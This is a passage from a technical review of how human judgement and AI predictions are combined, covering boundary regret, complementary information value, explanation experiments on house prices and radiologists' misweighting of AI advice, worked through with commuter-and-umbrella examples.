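If a missed collapse is 20% worse than a false alarm, the decision threshold is about 45%. None of these all-clears would then justify changing the models' answer on its own. The radiologists have information that the models lack, but in this group it is useful only to someone who considers a false alarm at least about as bad as a missed collapse.

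The radiologists saw only the X-rays, so a better model might find whatever they noticed. The X-ray result applies only to these eight models, whereas the emergency-room result applies to any algorithm limited to the same nine facts.

Alur, Laine and colleagues then applied the grouping method to the bleeding patients in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024). The doctors' decisions still predicted outcomes within groups that simple decision trees couldn't divide further. But adding those decisions to the forecasts reduced the average quadratic penalty only from 0.144 to 0.136, and the difference was not statistically significant.

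The researchers also considered rules that admit everyone in a group, discharge everyone, or leave the choice to the doctor. One rule automatically admits the highest-risk group, 7.6% of patients, and leaves the rest to doctors. It produces the same errors as doctors alone, because the doctors already admitted everyone in that group. Another rule leaves only one of the seven groups to doctors and automates 86% of decisions. It catches 97.4% of serious cases instead of 99.7%, but needlessly admits 53.6% of the other patients instead of 77%.

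If 42% of patients are serious cases, then per 1,000 patients the second rule misses about 10 more serious cases but avoids about 136 needless admissions. So it is better only if missing a serious case is less than about 14 times as bad as a needless admission. Alur and colleagues note that guidelines call for catching at least 99% of serious cases, which would rule out the second rule. They treat the decision-maker's utility function as "beyond the scope of this work".

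### Boundary regret

Nidhish Shah (not the Shah who works with Alur) and colleagues argue that an audit should include utility from the start. Before paying for human review, a hospital needs to know whether the human's knowledge could change the best action, and how much that change would be worth.

Let *b* be the probabilities that a model gives to the possible states and $b_h$ the probabilities after also hearing the human's judgement *h*. Let $u(a,b)$ be the expected payoff of action *a* under belief *b*, let $V(b)$ be the highest expected payoff available, and let $a_0$ be the best action given the model alone. *Boundary regret* is the expected loss from sticking with $a_0$ after hearing the human:

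$$\mathrm{BR}(h) = V(b_h) - u(a_0, b_h).$$

Its average over everything the human might say equals the value of consulting the human. The proof takes three lines:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_h[V(b_h)] - V(b) &= \mathbb{E}_h[V(b_h)] - u(a_0,b)\\
&= \mathbb{E}_h[V(b_h)] - \mathbb{E}_h[u(a_0,b_h)]\\
&= \mathbb{E}_h[\mathrm{BR}(h)].
\end{aligned}$$

The first line holds because $a_0$ is the best action under *b*. The second holds because updated beliefs average out to the original belief, so hearing the human doesn't change the average payoff of a fixed action. The third is the definition of boundary regret.

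For the commuter who loses 50 from either error, $a_0$ after an alert is to take the umbrella. If the sky looks dry, the expected loss is 28.8 from taking it and 21.2 from leaving it, so the boundary regret is 7.6. This happens on 17% of days, so the average is 1.3, as before. For the original commuter, the boundary regret is zero whatever the sky looks like.

Boundary regret is never negative, so its average is zero only if $a_0$ remains optimal whatever the human says. This is De Lara and Gossner's condition applied to human review. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the identity is a version of a classical result, and they verified their proof with Lean, a proof checker. Their contribution is to turn the identity into a score for each case and each human reader.

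Their criticism applies less to Guo and colleagues, whose complementary information value already depends on the payoff function. But Guo and colleagues used the quadratic rule in their demonstrations, under which any change in belief changes the best report. Any signal that improves the forecast therefore has positive value, even if it would never change a choice between two actions.

### Tests on simulated cases and chest X-rays

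Shah and colleagues first simulated decisions in which they knew the true value of consulting the human. They used log-loss, a proper scoring rule, to measure improvements in forecasting. Its penalty is −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A 50% forecast receives a penalty of 0.69 whether or not the event happens.

In one set of simulations, the human signal improved log-loss by 0.408 on average and had positive boundary regret in 38% of cases. In another, it improved log-loss by 0.595, but a safe action was the best choice at every belief the signal could produce, and the estimated boundary regret was correctly zero in every case. Shah and colleagues designed this second set so that the safe action would always be best, so it shows that a very informative signal can be worthless but doesn't measure how often this happens.

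The evidence from real experts comes from CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays. Shah and colleagues combined an image model's predictions with the answers of five radiologists on five conditions, such as a collapsed lung or an enlarged heart. This gave 25 radiologist-condition pairs, each with about 350 test images. For each pair, they calculated the correlation across images between how much the radiologist's answer improved the log-loss and its boundary regret. They did this for each of three payoff functions.

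| Payoff function | Decision threshold | Average correlation | Pairs with any boundary regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct answers earn 1 | 1/2 | +0.477 | 25 of 25 |
| Correctly detecting disease earns 5 | 1/6 | −0.051 | 25 of 25 |
| Correctly ruling out disease earns 5 | 5/6 | −0.112 | 7 of 25 |

The model, radiologists and images were the same in every row. The last correlation is based on only seven pairs, so its negative sign means little. The stronger result is that the other 18 pairs had no boundary regret on any image at a threshold of 5/6. The model rarely gave a probability near 5/6, so the radiologists' input rarely changed which action was best. Even on the tenth of images where they disagreed most with the model, the boundary regret was zero 97% of the time, compared with 11% at a threshold of 1/2.

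In a larger analysis with six versions of the model and eight radiologists, the average correlations between expertise and decision value were +0.470, +0.196 and −0.056. The correlation again weakened as the payoffs changed, but it remained positive at a threshold of 1/6.

Although the correlation was near zero, the radiologists' answers substantially raised the average payoff at the 1/6 threshold. The correlation shows only that the images where they most improved the forecast were not the ones where they most improved the decision.

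Some of the improvement credited to the radiologists may have come from correcting the model. Before the comparison, Shah and colleagues adjusted the model's own predictions only by making them more or less extreme, which never moves a prediction across 50%. They then produced the combined predictions with a regression fitted to the true labels, which could also correct a general tendency to predict too much or too little disease. The results below imply that the model alone was wrong on at least a third of the images at the 1/2 threshold, so there was much to correct. The labels were also the majority votes of the other radiologists, so a radiologist's apparent expertise may partly reflect habits of judgement shared with colleagues.

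### Choosing which cases to review

A hospital may have enough radiologists to check only some of a model's answers. Shah and colleagues compared several ways of choosing which images to check when no radiologist has seen them yet. One ranks images by expected boundary regret, which requires predicting what the radiologist will say. A simpler rule picks the images whose predicted probability is closest to the decision threshold. A third picks the images where the radiologist is expected to improve the forecast most, as an audit of predictive expertise would suggest.

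The table shows how much the average payoff per image rises when radiologists review 20% of the images. The payoffs have different scales, so only numbers in the same column are comparable.

| Images chosen by | Threshold 1/2 | Threshold 1/6 | Threshold 5/6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected boundary regret | 0.164 | 0.191 | 0.003 |
| Distance to the threshold | 0.144 | 0.189 | 0.003 |
| Expected improvement in the forecast | 0.092 | 0.129 | 0.000 |
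| Chance | 0.076 | 0.109 | 0.001 |

At a threshold of 1/2, boundary regret beat the distance rule in 22 of the 25 pairs and lost in one. At 1/6, the two tied in 18 pairs, and the distance rule was very slightly ahead on average when radiologists could review half the images. At 5/6, there was almost nothing to gain by any method. In the larger analysis, boundary regret also had a clear advantage at 1/6, gaining 0.156 against the distance rule's 0.125 when radiologists reviewed 20% of the images.

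The distance rule does well because a small change in belief is enough to change the action when a case is close to the threshold. It also needs no data on the radiologists, so a hospital that knows its payoffs but has no record of past answers could start with this rule and still get most of the benefit. Choosing images by expected improvement in the forecast was only slightly better than choosing them at random.

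### When the actions or payoffs are not settled

Boundary regret assumes a fixed list of actions, and a new action can make worthless knowledge valuable. Suppose the original commuter, who loses 100 from a soaking, also owns a hooded jacket. Wearing it means a loss of 20 on a dry day and 35 on a rainy one. After an alert with a dry-looking sky, the expected loss is 26 with the jacket and 29 with the umbrella. The jacket is the best choice only in this situation, but that is enough to make the sky reading worth 0.4 per day. Similarly, a doctor's doubts might not justify sending a patient home but might justify another test.

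Assessing people one at a time can also hide their value. Suppose the original commuter has no jacket but has a partner who reads the sky equally well and whose mistakes are independent. Neither reading alone adds any value to the alert, but together they are worth 1.7 per day. If both people think the sky looks dry after an alert, the chance of rain falls to 24%, and the commuter should leave the umbrella at home. If both think it looks rainy and there is no alert, the chance rises to 37%, and the commuter should take the umbrella.

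Knowing the payoffs is the hardest requirement in practice. Shah and colleagues tested boundary regret with the wrong payoffs by choosing images with the 1/2 threshold and then scoring the decisions with the payoffs for 1/6. When radiologists reviewed up to 20% of the images, the wrong ranking selected none of the images that the correct ranking did. When they reviewed half, the gain from the wrong ranking works out at about 0.21 per image, compared with 0.41 for the correct ranking, 0.31 for expected improvement in the forecast and 0.27 for random choice. A hospital that used boundary regret with badly wrong payoffs could therefore do worse than one that ignored payoffs.

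Like the quadratic rule, log-loss averages decision losses over every threshold. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that log-loss gives more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, where one error is far worse than the other. A signal that improves either score must therefore be valuable at some thresholds, which is the best argument for predictive measures when people dispute the payoffs or expect them to change. However, those thresholds may not be the ones that matter to a particular hospital.

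Flores and colleagues propose averaging the losses only over thresholds that someone might reasonably hold. Doctors at a clinic might agree that the risk threshold for a biopsy lies between 5% and 20% without agreeing on the exact figure. For people who already have the rain alert, the sky reading has value on average over thresholds from 5% to 20%, but none over thresholds from 25% to 40%. People who know their threshold lies in the second range can ignore the sky without settling on an exact figure.

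## Experiments on whether measured value predicts better joint decisions

Complementary information value is the most that a rational agent could gain from a signal, and real people may gain much less. It is a good guide to choosing an AI model only if models that score higher on it also help people more. Guo and colleagues tested whether they do in a preregistered experiment, meaning that they fixed the hypotheses and analysis in advance.

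### Two equally accurate models of house prices

The 421 American participants guessed the sale prices of houses in Ames, Iowa. Each participant judged 12 houses, drawn at random from a set of 733. They first guessed all 12 prices alone, then saw an AI's prediction for each house and could revise their guess. They earned $3 plus a bonus of up to $3, which shrank as the average squared error of their guesses grew.

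For each house, the screen showed the year it was built, its living area, garage capacity, number of fireplaces, the year of its last remodelling, and a rating of its materials and finish. Guo and colleagues relabelled the last two "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and rescaled their values, so participants could see the numbers but not interpret them.

One AI model used all six facts, and the other used only the four that people could interpret. Guo and colleagues added noise to the first model's inputs so that it would be no more accurate than the second. The models' average errors were 14.30% and 14.51% of the sale price, respectively. The first model still had more to offer people because it used information that they couldn't. Its complementary value was 4.61 percentage points of error, compared with 2.00 for the second.

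Participants' average error fell by 6.24 points with the high-value model's help and by 5.96 points with the low-value model's. The paper presents this as support for the measure, but the gap is only 0.28 points, or $560 on a $200,000 house. Either model is typically wrong by nearly $29,000 on such a house. The appendix gives a p-value of 0.555 for the difference, corrected for four comparisons. Even without the correction it would be about 0.14, so a gap this large could easily arise by chance between two equally helpful models.

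One likely reason for the small gap is that participants had more to gain from correcting their own mistakes than from the models' extra information. Error fell by more than the complementary value of either model, which is possible because advice can also help people make better use of what they already know. By these figures, at least 4 of the 6 points gained with the low-value model came from this better use of existing knowledge, and any model of similar accuracy could have provided them.

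Participants who saw only a prediction also had no way to know which kind of model had made it, so they couldn't give the high-value model more weight where that would help, as a rational agent would.

### The value of a single prediction

Guo and colleagues hoped that an explanation would help people see where a prediction could add to their own judgement. To build one, they needed the value of a single prediction, whereas complementary value is an average over all of them. They call this the *instance-level agent-complementary information value*, or ILIV. Suppose the signal that turned up is *v*, and the agent is told that it was *v′*. If *d* is the person's decision, then

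$$\mathrm{ILIV}^{v}(v';D) = \mathbb{E}\left[S(a^*(v',d),\omega) - S(a^*(d),\omega)\mid v\right].$$

Normally *v′* and *v* are the same, and the formula gives the average gain from the signal when it appears. For the commuter who reads the sky with 70% accuracy, the rain alert adds 6.1 on days with an alert and 6.8 on days without one, for an overall average of 6.5 per day.

The formula also covers a misinformed agent. If someone tells the agent there was no alert on a day when there was one, the agent leaves the umbrella at home whatever the sky looks like. The expected loss that day rises from 24.5 to 63.2, so the false report has a value of −38.7.

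### Dividing a prediction among its features

SHAP is a widely used method for explaining a prediction. It starts from the model's average prediction, reveals the features of the case one at a time, and records how much each one moves the prediction. The size of each move depends on which features came before, so SHAP averages over every possible order, as Shapley's method does for the value of several signals. If $g(T)$ is the model's expected prediction when only the features in the set *T* are known, and there are *m* features in all, the share of feature *i* is

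$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \not\ni i} \frac{|T|!\,(m-|T|-1)!}{m!}\left[g(T\cup\{i\}) - g(T)\right].$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *T* come before *i*.

ILIV-SHAP, the new method, keeps the same weights but replaces each partial prediction $g(T)$ with its ILIV. To illustrate the difference, suppose a house with two features is worth $220,000 and a person has guessed $210,000. Suppose also that past cases show that the best estimate from that guess alone is $200,000, and that the best estimate from a guess and a prediction together is their average. The table gives amounts in thousands of dollars.

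| Features revealed | Prediction | Agent's estimate | Squared error | Value added to the guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 195 | 625 | −225 |
| Living area | 200 | 205 | 225 | 175 |
| Finish | 190 | 200 | 400 | 0 |
| Both | 230 | 220 | 0 | 400 |

The guess alone has a squared error of 400, and the last column shows how much each prediction reduces it. For SHAP, living area moves the prediction by 20 if it comes first and by 40 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 30. The share of the finish is 20, and the two shares add up to the move from 180 to 230. For ILIV-SHAP, living area adds 400 to the prediction's value in either position, and the finish adds 225. These shares sum to 625, more than the prediction's value of 400, because they also offset the error that the average prediction would have added.

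The method, as defined, uses only the partial prediction, regardless of which features produced it. It credits a feature for making the prediction more useful, even if the person had already considered that feature. In the example, living area would get the larger share of the credit even if it was the only thing the person had looked at.

### What the highlights did

Participants saw one of three screens. The first showed only the AI's prediction beside the six facts. The second added each feature's SHAP contribution in dollars. For example, having no fireplace lowered one prediction by $13,300. The third also ranked the features by ILIV-SHAP and highlighted those above a threshold. Participants were told in a note that the highlights marked where the model had a significant amount of information that people lacked. The table shows the drop in average error in percentage points.

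| | Prediction only | With SHAP | With SHAP and highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-value model | 5.96 | 5.88 | 6.94 |
| Low-value model | 6.33 | 6.22 | 5.31 |

With the high-value model, the highlights improved on SHAP alone by 1.06 points (p = 0.002) and on the bare prediction by 0.98 points (p = 0.010). Participants who saw the highlights took about as long as the others.

Without the highlights, the low-value model did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance. The high-value model's small overall lead therefore comes entirely from the people who saw highlights. This is weak support for using complementary value to choose a model when people will see its predictions without special explanation.

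The highlights seem to have done about as much harm with the low-value model as they did good with the other model. With the low-value model, error fell by 0.91 points less when people saw the highlights than when they saw SHAP alone, and by 1.02 points less than when they saw only the prediction. Guo and colleagues did not report tests of these differences. Averaged over the two models, the three screens were almost equally helpful.

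The note on the screen may explain the harm. With the high-value model, a highlight could draw attention to Feature X or Y, which participants had been unable to use. With the low-value model, participants could already interpret every highlighted feature and had probably considered it. Someone who believed the note and adjusted for living area again would count it twice. The highlights don't seem to have made people more deferential in general, since people who saw them with the low-value model made final guesses about as far from the AI's predictions as people who saw SHAP alone. If double counting is the explanation, a developer should measure a model's complementary value before adding highlights, and leave them out when it is low.

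The experiment can't separate the effect of which features were highlighted from the effect of highlighting itself, because no participants saw highlights on arbitrary features. In Lai and Tan's earlier study of fake reviews, highlighting random words helped nearly as much as highlighting the influential ones.

The tests may also overstate statistical significance, because they treat each participant's results for the 12 houses as independent observations, although one person's results tend to resemble each other. If the correlation between them were only 0.1, the p-value of 0.002 would rise to about 0.07.

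The regression that produced the estimates is a bigger worry, because as printed it assumes that the spread of errors shrinks by the same proportion between the two rounds in every group. If errors fall by a third everywhere, a group that starts at 21% improves by 7 points and a group that starts at 18% improves by 6, even though both got the same help. An explanation that helped in the second round would reduce its group's overall errors, which could even lower the group's estimated improvement. If Guo and colleagues fitted the formula as printed, the comparisons between groups are unreliable. They have released the data and code, so anyone can check by comparing the raw errors.

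They also based participants' bonuses on squared error in dollars but reported the results as percentage errors. A 10% error on a $400,000 house reduced the bonus 16 times as much as a 10% error on a $100,000 house, but the two errors count equally in the reported results.

### Four tasks with advice from a crowd

The appendix reports a second test, using data that Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues collected for another purpose in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021). Participants dated paintings, recognised cities from photographs, spotted sarcasm, or judged whether someone earned at least $50,000 a year. They stated their confidence before and after receiving advice. Guo and colleagues calculated the advice's complementary value in each task and compared it with how much participants improved, measuring both by squared error.

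| Task | Complementary value | Error without advice | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 0.177 | 0.243 | 0.058 |
| Sarcasm | 0.163 | 0.214 | 0.037 |
| Income | 0.115 | 0.200 | 0.014 |
| Cities | 0.092 | 0.196 | 0.034 |

They conclude that complementary value predicts the improvement. The correlation is about 0.69, but with only four tasks, unrelated numbers would correlate at least that strongly about 31% of the time. The cities task had the lowest complementary value but more than twice the improvement of the income task. People's error without advice ranks the tasks in the same order as complementary value and correlates more strongly with the improvement, at 0.85. That is partly because the improvement is measured from this error, but these data give no reason to prefer complementary value, the more complicated measure.

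Guo and colleagues describe the advice as a classifier's confidence, but Vodrahalli and colleagues produced it by averaging the answers of about 50 people. Half the time they shifted the average by a fifth of the scale, either towards the correct answer or away from it. Participants saw the advice labelled as coming from a person or an AI.

Each task had only 32 questions, so a particular confidence figure could reveal which question it belonged to, and therefore the answer. The estimated complementary value for paintings, 0.177, looks too high for this reason. An agent with no information can keep its squared error on a yes-or-no question to 0.25 by always answering 50%, so the estimate implies that an agent with both sources could reduce its error to 0.073 or less. A source whose answers were all equally reliable would have to be right 92% of the time to achieve that error, but this advice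 was right about 77% of the time.

### Explanations that contain nothing new

Guo and colleagues presented their paper on explanations at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. It starts from their proof, described earlier, that an explanation computed from the case and the prediction gives a rational agent no new information. The proof also applies to the house-price highlights, so any benefit from them must have come from helping people use information already on the screen.

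The paper describes two ways this could happen. Some people perceive the evidence imprecisely, and an explanation may be easier to read than the evidence. Others have accurate beliefs but choose badly, and an explanation may help them judge whether to trust the prediction. Someone who knows nothing about how the features relate to the outcome can't make that judgement. It would help them to know how often similar predictions are right, but not that Feature Y lowered a prediction by $6,200.

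Guo and colleagues propose three measures, to apply in order:

1. The *theoretic value of explanation* is what a rational agent gains from all the features, compared with knowing only the prior. It is the same for every explanation, and if it is small, no explanation can be expected to help much.
2. The *potential complementary value* is what the features could add to the decisions people already make without the explanation.
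3. The *behavioural value* is the average change in people's payoff when researchers give the explanation to a random half of them.

They also calculate how much of each of the first two values the explanation alone would provide. Suppose the features are the rain alert and the look of the sky, which together are worth 17 to a rational agent. A caption that only describes the sky is worth 10.5 to someone with no other information. It adds nothing for the commuter who has already looked at the sky, although the features could still add 6.5 to that commuter's decisions.

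Without the first two measures, it is hard to tell whether a weak result means the technique failed, the task was too easy or too hard, or the users had a different scoring rule in mind (Hullman, *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*).

### The measures applied

In the paper's running example, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. Ordering it scores 1 if the patient is ill and 0 if not, while not ordering it always scores 0.5. Using hospital records, Guo and colleagues estimate the theoretic value at about 0.12, roughly a quarter of what an agent could score without any features. They compare SHAP and a similar method called LIME with two explanations that show the doctor a similar past case. The past cases were more informative by themselves, but all four explanations contained much less information than the features.

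The potential complementary value was also about 0.12, which implies that the doctors' decisions contained almost none of the available information. But Guo and colleagues generated those decisions by applying a rule to radiologists' reports, so this result is weak evidence about how doctors decide.

Guo and colleagues then reanalysed two of the experiments discussed earlier. In the fake-review study, all three explanations helped. Showing participants two similar reviews raised accuracy by 8 percentage points, an effect between those of random and meaningful highlighting. In Bansal and colleagues' study of beer and book reviews, the explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. Guo and colleagues found that these explanations contained little information that people's decisions did not already reflect, and argue that their method would have predicted the poor result.

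It may have done, but they made this prediction after the results were known, and the fake-review study shows a weakness in the reasoning. Randomly highlighted words helped people even though they contain little information about whether a review is fake, so an explanation can help without containing much that people lack. The room for improvement may be the better guide, and researchers can measure it in a pilot study before they design any explanation.

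In the last demonstration, Guo and colleagues trained one small language model on toxic comments and another on harmless ones. An auditor had to tell which of the two had produced a piece of text. The explanations described the patterns most active inside the model, which the researchers extracted with a tool called a sparse autoencoder.

| Patterns described | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
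| Gain in accuracy (percentage points) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Three patterns gave a rational agent nearly all the available information. The auditor kept improving with more than three, as one would expect if it extracted only part of the information from each description. However, the auditor was another language model, Qwen3-14B, standing in for a person, so the result illustrates the method but is not evidence about human auditors.

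### Planted information and real expertise

When researchers construct a task, they can know what the right result would be. In the house-price experiment, they knew the true prices, had set the payoffs, and had planted information that only one model could use. If a measure had failed to rank that model higher, they would have known the measure was wrong.

In *ComplLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) use the same approach to test a language model they trained to find information that a recommendation doesn't reflect. They generated artificial diagnoses from the findings in radiology reports, then generated recommendations without using two of those findings, fluid in the lungs and fluid around them. They report that the model recovered the missing information. With real diagnoses, nobody knows which findings a recommendation doesn't reflect, so they asked a cardiologist and an internist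 in interviews whether the model's suggestions were plausible.

The house-price task provides weaker evidence about professionals. Participants needed no expertise and could lose at most a $3 bonus. Everything they knew about a house was on the screen, whereas an estate agent may have walked through it and noticed the damp. The advantage the experiment gave them was also unusual, since they could see the two disguised features but not read them. Guo and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and say that real deployments still need testing.

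An experiment closer to real work gives less encouraging results for SHAP. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) had 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, review cases that included real financial transactions. Over 3,735 reviews, they compared giving reviewers no explanation with giving them explanations from eight versions of SHAP. The versions differ in what they assume about a feature that hasn't been revealed yet.

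None of the eight versions reliably improved accuracy, though the estimates are too rough to rule out a modest benefit. The study also counted every error equally, which a bank would not do if it loses more by missing a fraud than by questioning an honest customer. Three of the versions raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 49% to 58%, so reviewers felt surer of their decisions without a reliable gain in accuracy.

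## How people misweigh advice, and what it costs

When advice fails to help, either it contained little that the person didn't already know or the person used it badly. Amin and colleagues separate these two causes in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*. If *H* is what the person knows and *A* is the AI's advice, then

$$\text{benefit of the advice} = v(A \mid H) - \text{penalty}.$$

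The first term is the advice's *marginal value*, the most that a rational agent with the person's knowledge could gain from it. The penalty is what the person loses by using the advice less well than that agent would. Under the quadratic rule, the penalty is the average squared gap between the probability the person states and the one the agent would state. The marginal value can't be negative, but when the penalty exceeds it, the person would have done better without the advice.

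The formula assumes that people make the best use of their own knowledge when they decide alone. If they don't, as was probably the case in the house-price experiment, the true benefit is larger by the amount they lost through their mistakes.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Someone who hears a rumour from two friends may feel twice as sure of it, even if both friends heard it from the same neighbour. Treating sources as independent when they share evidence is called *correlation neglect*. Amin and colleagues focus on this error, which Enke and Zimmermann had shown in laboratory experiments.

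Suppose a commuter loses 60 by carrying an umbrella needlessly and 40 by getting soaked, so the decision threshold is a 60% chance of rain. As before, it rains on 30% of days and the commuter reads the sky with 70% accuracy, so even when the sky looks rainy, the chance of rain is only 50%. That is below the threshold, so the commuter should never take the umbrella, and the expected loss is 0.3 × 40 = 12.

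The commuter then installs an app that judges the weather from a photograph of the same sky and always agrees with the commuter's own reading. The app adds no information, so its marginal value is zero. But a commuter who thinks it is an independent source with 70% accuracy counts the same evidence twice. When the sky looks rainy, the commuter's own reading moves the odds of rain from 3:7 to 1:1, and the app's reading then moves them to 7:3. The commuter now believes the chance of rain is 70%, which is above the threshold, and takes the umbrella.

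The sky looks rainy on 42% of days, and half of those days are dry. Carrying an umbrella needlessly on those dry days adds 0.21 × 60 = 12.6 to the expected loss. On another 9% of days it rains although the sky looked dry, which adds 0.09 × 40 = 3.6. The total is 16.2, so the app has raised the expected loss by 4.2 even though it gave the commuter no new information.

Double counting does no harm when it leaves the decision unchanged. The original commuter, with a threshold of 1/3, already takes the umbrella at 50% and would do the same at 70%. The forecast still gets worse, with its average penalty under the quadratic rule rising from 0.181 to 0.202.

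The error can be much larger when the state is rare. Amin and colleagues describe a disease that affects one patient in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of ill patients and 1% of healthy ones. The chance of disease is only 6.5% after one flag but 83% after two independent flags. Two flags might therefore justify treatment when one would not, so the AI's marginal value to the doctor can be greater than its value alone. But if the AI only repeats what the doctor noticed, the chance after two flags is still 6.5%, and a doctor who neglects the correlation believes it is 83%.

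### How much overlap is too much

Most advice partly repeats what the person already knows. To measure how much, Amin and colleagues imagine that the person and the AI each estimate a number, such as tomorrow's temperature, by averaging clues from a common pool. All clues are equally reliable and have independent errors. The *overlap* λ is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has.

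Let *h* be the number of clues the person has, *a* the number the AI has, and *n* the number of clues that the prior is worth. In units of the squared error of a single clue, the average squared errors are

$$\text{person alone: } \frac{1}{n+h}, \qquad \text{AI alone: } \frac{1}{n+a}, \qquad \text{advised person: } \frac{1}{T} + \frac{2\lambda a}{T^2},$$

where *T* = *n* + *h* + *a*. The advised person here weights both averages correctly except for believing that no clues are shared. If that belief were true, the error would be 1/*T*. The last term is the cost of the overlap, which includes both the smaller amount of new information and the double counting.

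Advice helps this person if the third expression is smaller than the first. Multiplying both by *T*²(*n* + *h*) and simplifying gives

$$a > (2\lambda - 1)(n+h).$$

Advice always helps when fewer than half of the AI's clues are shared, because the right-hand side is then negative. When more than half are shared, advice does harm unless the AI is strong enough for its new clues to outweigh the double counting. Similar algebra shows that the AI alone beats the advised person when 2λ*a*(*n* + *a*) > *h*(*n* + *h* + *a*).

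Suppose the person has 25 clues, the prior is worth another 25, and 60% of the AI's clues are shared. The table sets the error of the person alone at 100.

| AI's clues | AI alone | Advised person who double counts | Rational agent with both averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 167 | 101 | 98 |
| 20 | 111 | 96 | 92 |
| 35 | 83 | 88 | 82 |

With 5 clues the AI has a little to offer, but the penalty is greater than its marginal value. With 20 there is complementary performance, since the advised person beats both the person alone and the AI alone. With 35 the person still gains from the advice but would do better to hand over the decision. The thresholds change with the overlap:

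| Overlap | Advice does harm | Advised person does best | AI alone does best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Never | Up to about 43 clues | Above 43 |
| 60% | Below 10 clues | From 10 to about 30 | Above 30 |
| 80% | Below 30 clues | Never | Above 25 |

Complementary performance is possible only if the overlap is below

$$\bar\lambda = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{h}{2(n+h)},$$

which is 75% here. A rational agent would always do at least as well with both sources as with the AI alone, so in this model the only reason to leave the person out is that they misuse the advice.

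Amin and colleagues argue that overlap stays roughly constant as AI improves, because an AI that draws more clues from the same pool picks up shared and new ones in the same proportion. They conclude that automation will eventually do best unless people learn to use advice better. This holds only if the AI keeps finding clues. If much of what a doctor knows comes from touching and talking to the patient, the AI may run out of clues in the records it can read before it reaches the threshold. In the 60% example, an AI limited to 20 clues would never do best alone.

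### Radiologists and an AI that outperforms most of them

The best field evidence comes from *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), in which 227 professional radiologists judged the probability of various chest conditions in past patients. The radiologists always saw the X-ray, and the researchers varied whether they also saw an AI's predicted probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. Some radiologists judged the same patients with each of these four combinations of information, at least two weeks apart, so the researchers could compare a radiologist's judgement of the same X-ray with and without the AI.

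Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists. By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and a statistical combination of the AI's predictions with a typical radiologist's was more accurate than the AI alone.

Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' probabilities about 18% closer to the AI's but didn't make the radiologists more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI didn't have, reduced their average error by 4%. With the AI's predictions, they became more accurate when the AI gave a condition a very low probability, but less accurate when it gave an intermediate one. A rational agent with correct beliefs could not have become less accurate in any group of cases defined by the AI's prediction, so the radiologists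 must have been misusing the predictions.

To find out how, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of belief updating:

$$\log(\text{final odds}) = b \cdot \log(\text{evidence from the AI}) + d \cdot \log(\text{own odds}).$$

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its prediction is if the condition is present than if it is absent. For a rational agent, *b* and *d* are both 1, and the agent judges the AI's evidence in light of what they have already seen. In the best-fitting version, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88, and the radiologists treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own. They therefore gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight it deserved and ignored its overlap with what they had seen in the same X-ray.

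A person can respond too little to new information and still respond to information that isn't new. Suppose the sky looks rainy, so the commuter's own estimate is 50%, and the independent 80% alert sounds. The chance of rain is now 80%, but someone with a radiologist's weights would put it at 59%. If the app merely repeats the commuter's reading of the sky, the chance is still 50%, but the same person would put it at 55%.

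Neglecting the overlap can even move a belief in the wrong direction. Suppose a condition affects 10% of patients and the AI puts one patient's chance at 30%. Taken alone, that is evidence of disease. But if the radiologist has spotted a shadow that usually leads the AI to predict 60%, a prediction of 30% suggests that the shadow is harmless. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that in 22.5% of assessments, the AI's prediction was evidence for disease on its own but evidence against it given what the radiologist had seen, or the reverse. The AI made radiologists less accurate in these cases, but considerably more accurate in the 25% of assessments where the model predicted a clear benefit.

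These weights limit how far the clue model's thresholds apply to real people, because the advised person in the model gives the AI's average full weight. Giving it a quarter of that weight partly protects against double counting. In the 60% example, if someone double counts but gives the AI's evidence quarter weight, their error is 99 with 5 clues, so the weak AI no longer does harm. With 35 clues, their error is 91 instead of 88, because they now give the AI's evidence too little weight. Persuading people to trust an AI more could therefore increase their error when the AI is weak and shares most of its evidence with them.

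The estimates describe the average radiologist, but individuals varied a good deal, and about 48% became more accurate with the AI. The researchers hadn't preregistered the belief-updating analysis, and the AI was an academic image classifier from 2019. The result also doesn't hold for all advice. Amin and colleagues note that AI has improved people's performance in skin-cancer diagnosis and in call centres.

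Agarwal and colleagues also worked out who should read which X-rays, given how the radiologists behaved. For one common finding, cloudy areas in the lungs, the best arrangement when a missed diagnosis was very harmful sent about half the cases to radiologists and the rest to the AI alone. Radiologists would read most of their cases without seeing the AI's prediction. If they had combined the evidence rationally, the best arrangement would have had them read far more cases with the AI's help.

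That calculation assumes radiologists would behave in the new arrangement as they did in the experiment. But a radiologist who knows the AI has already taken the easy cases should expect the remaining ones to be different, and may judge them differently.

### Giving every case the same weight

Even a person who gives advice the right weight on average can misweigh it in nearly every case. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) propose that people tend to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using much the same weight whether or not they have useful information that the algorithm lacks. They call this naïve advice-weighting.

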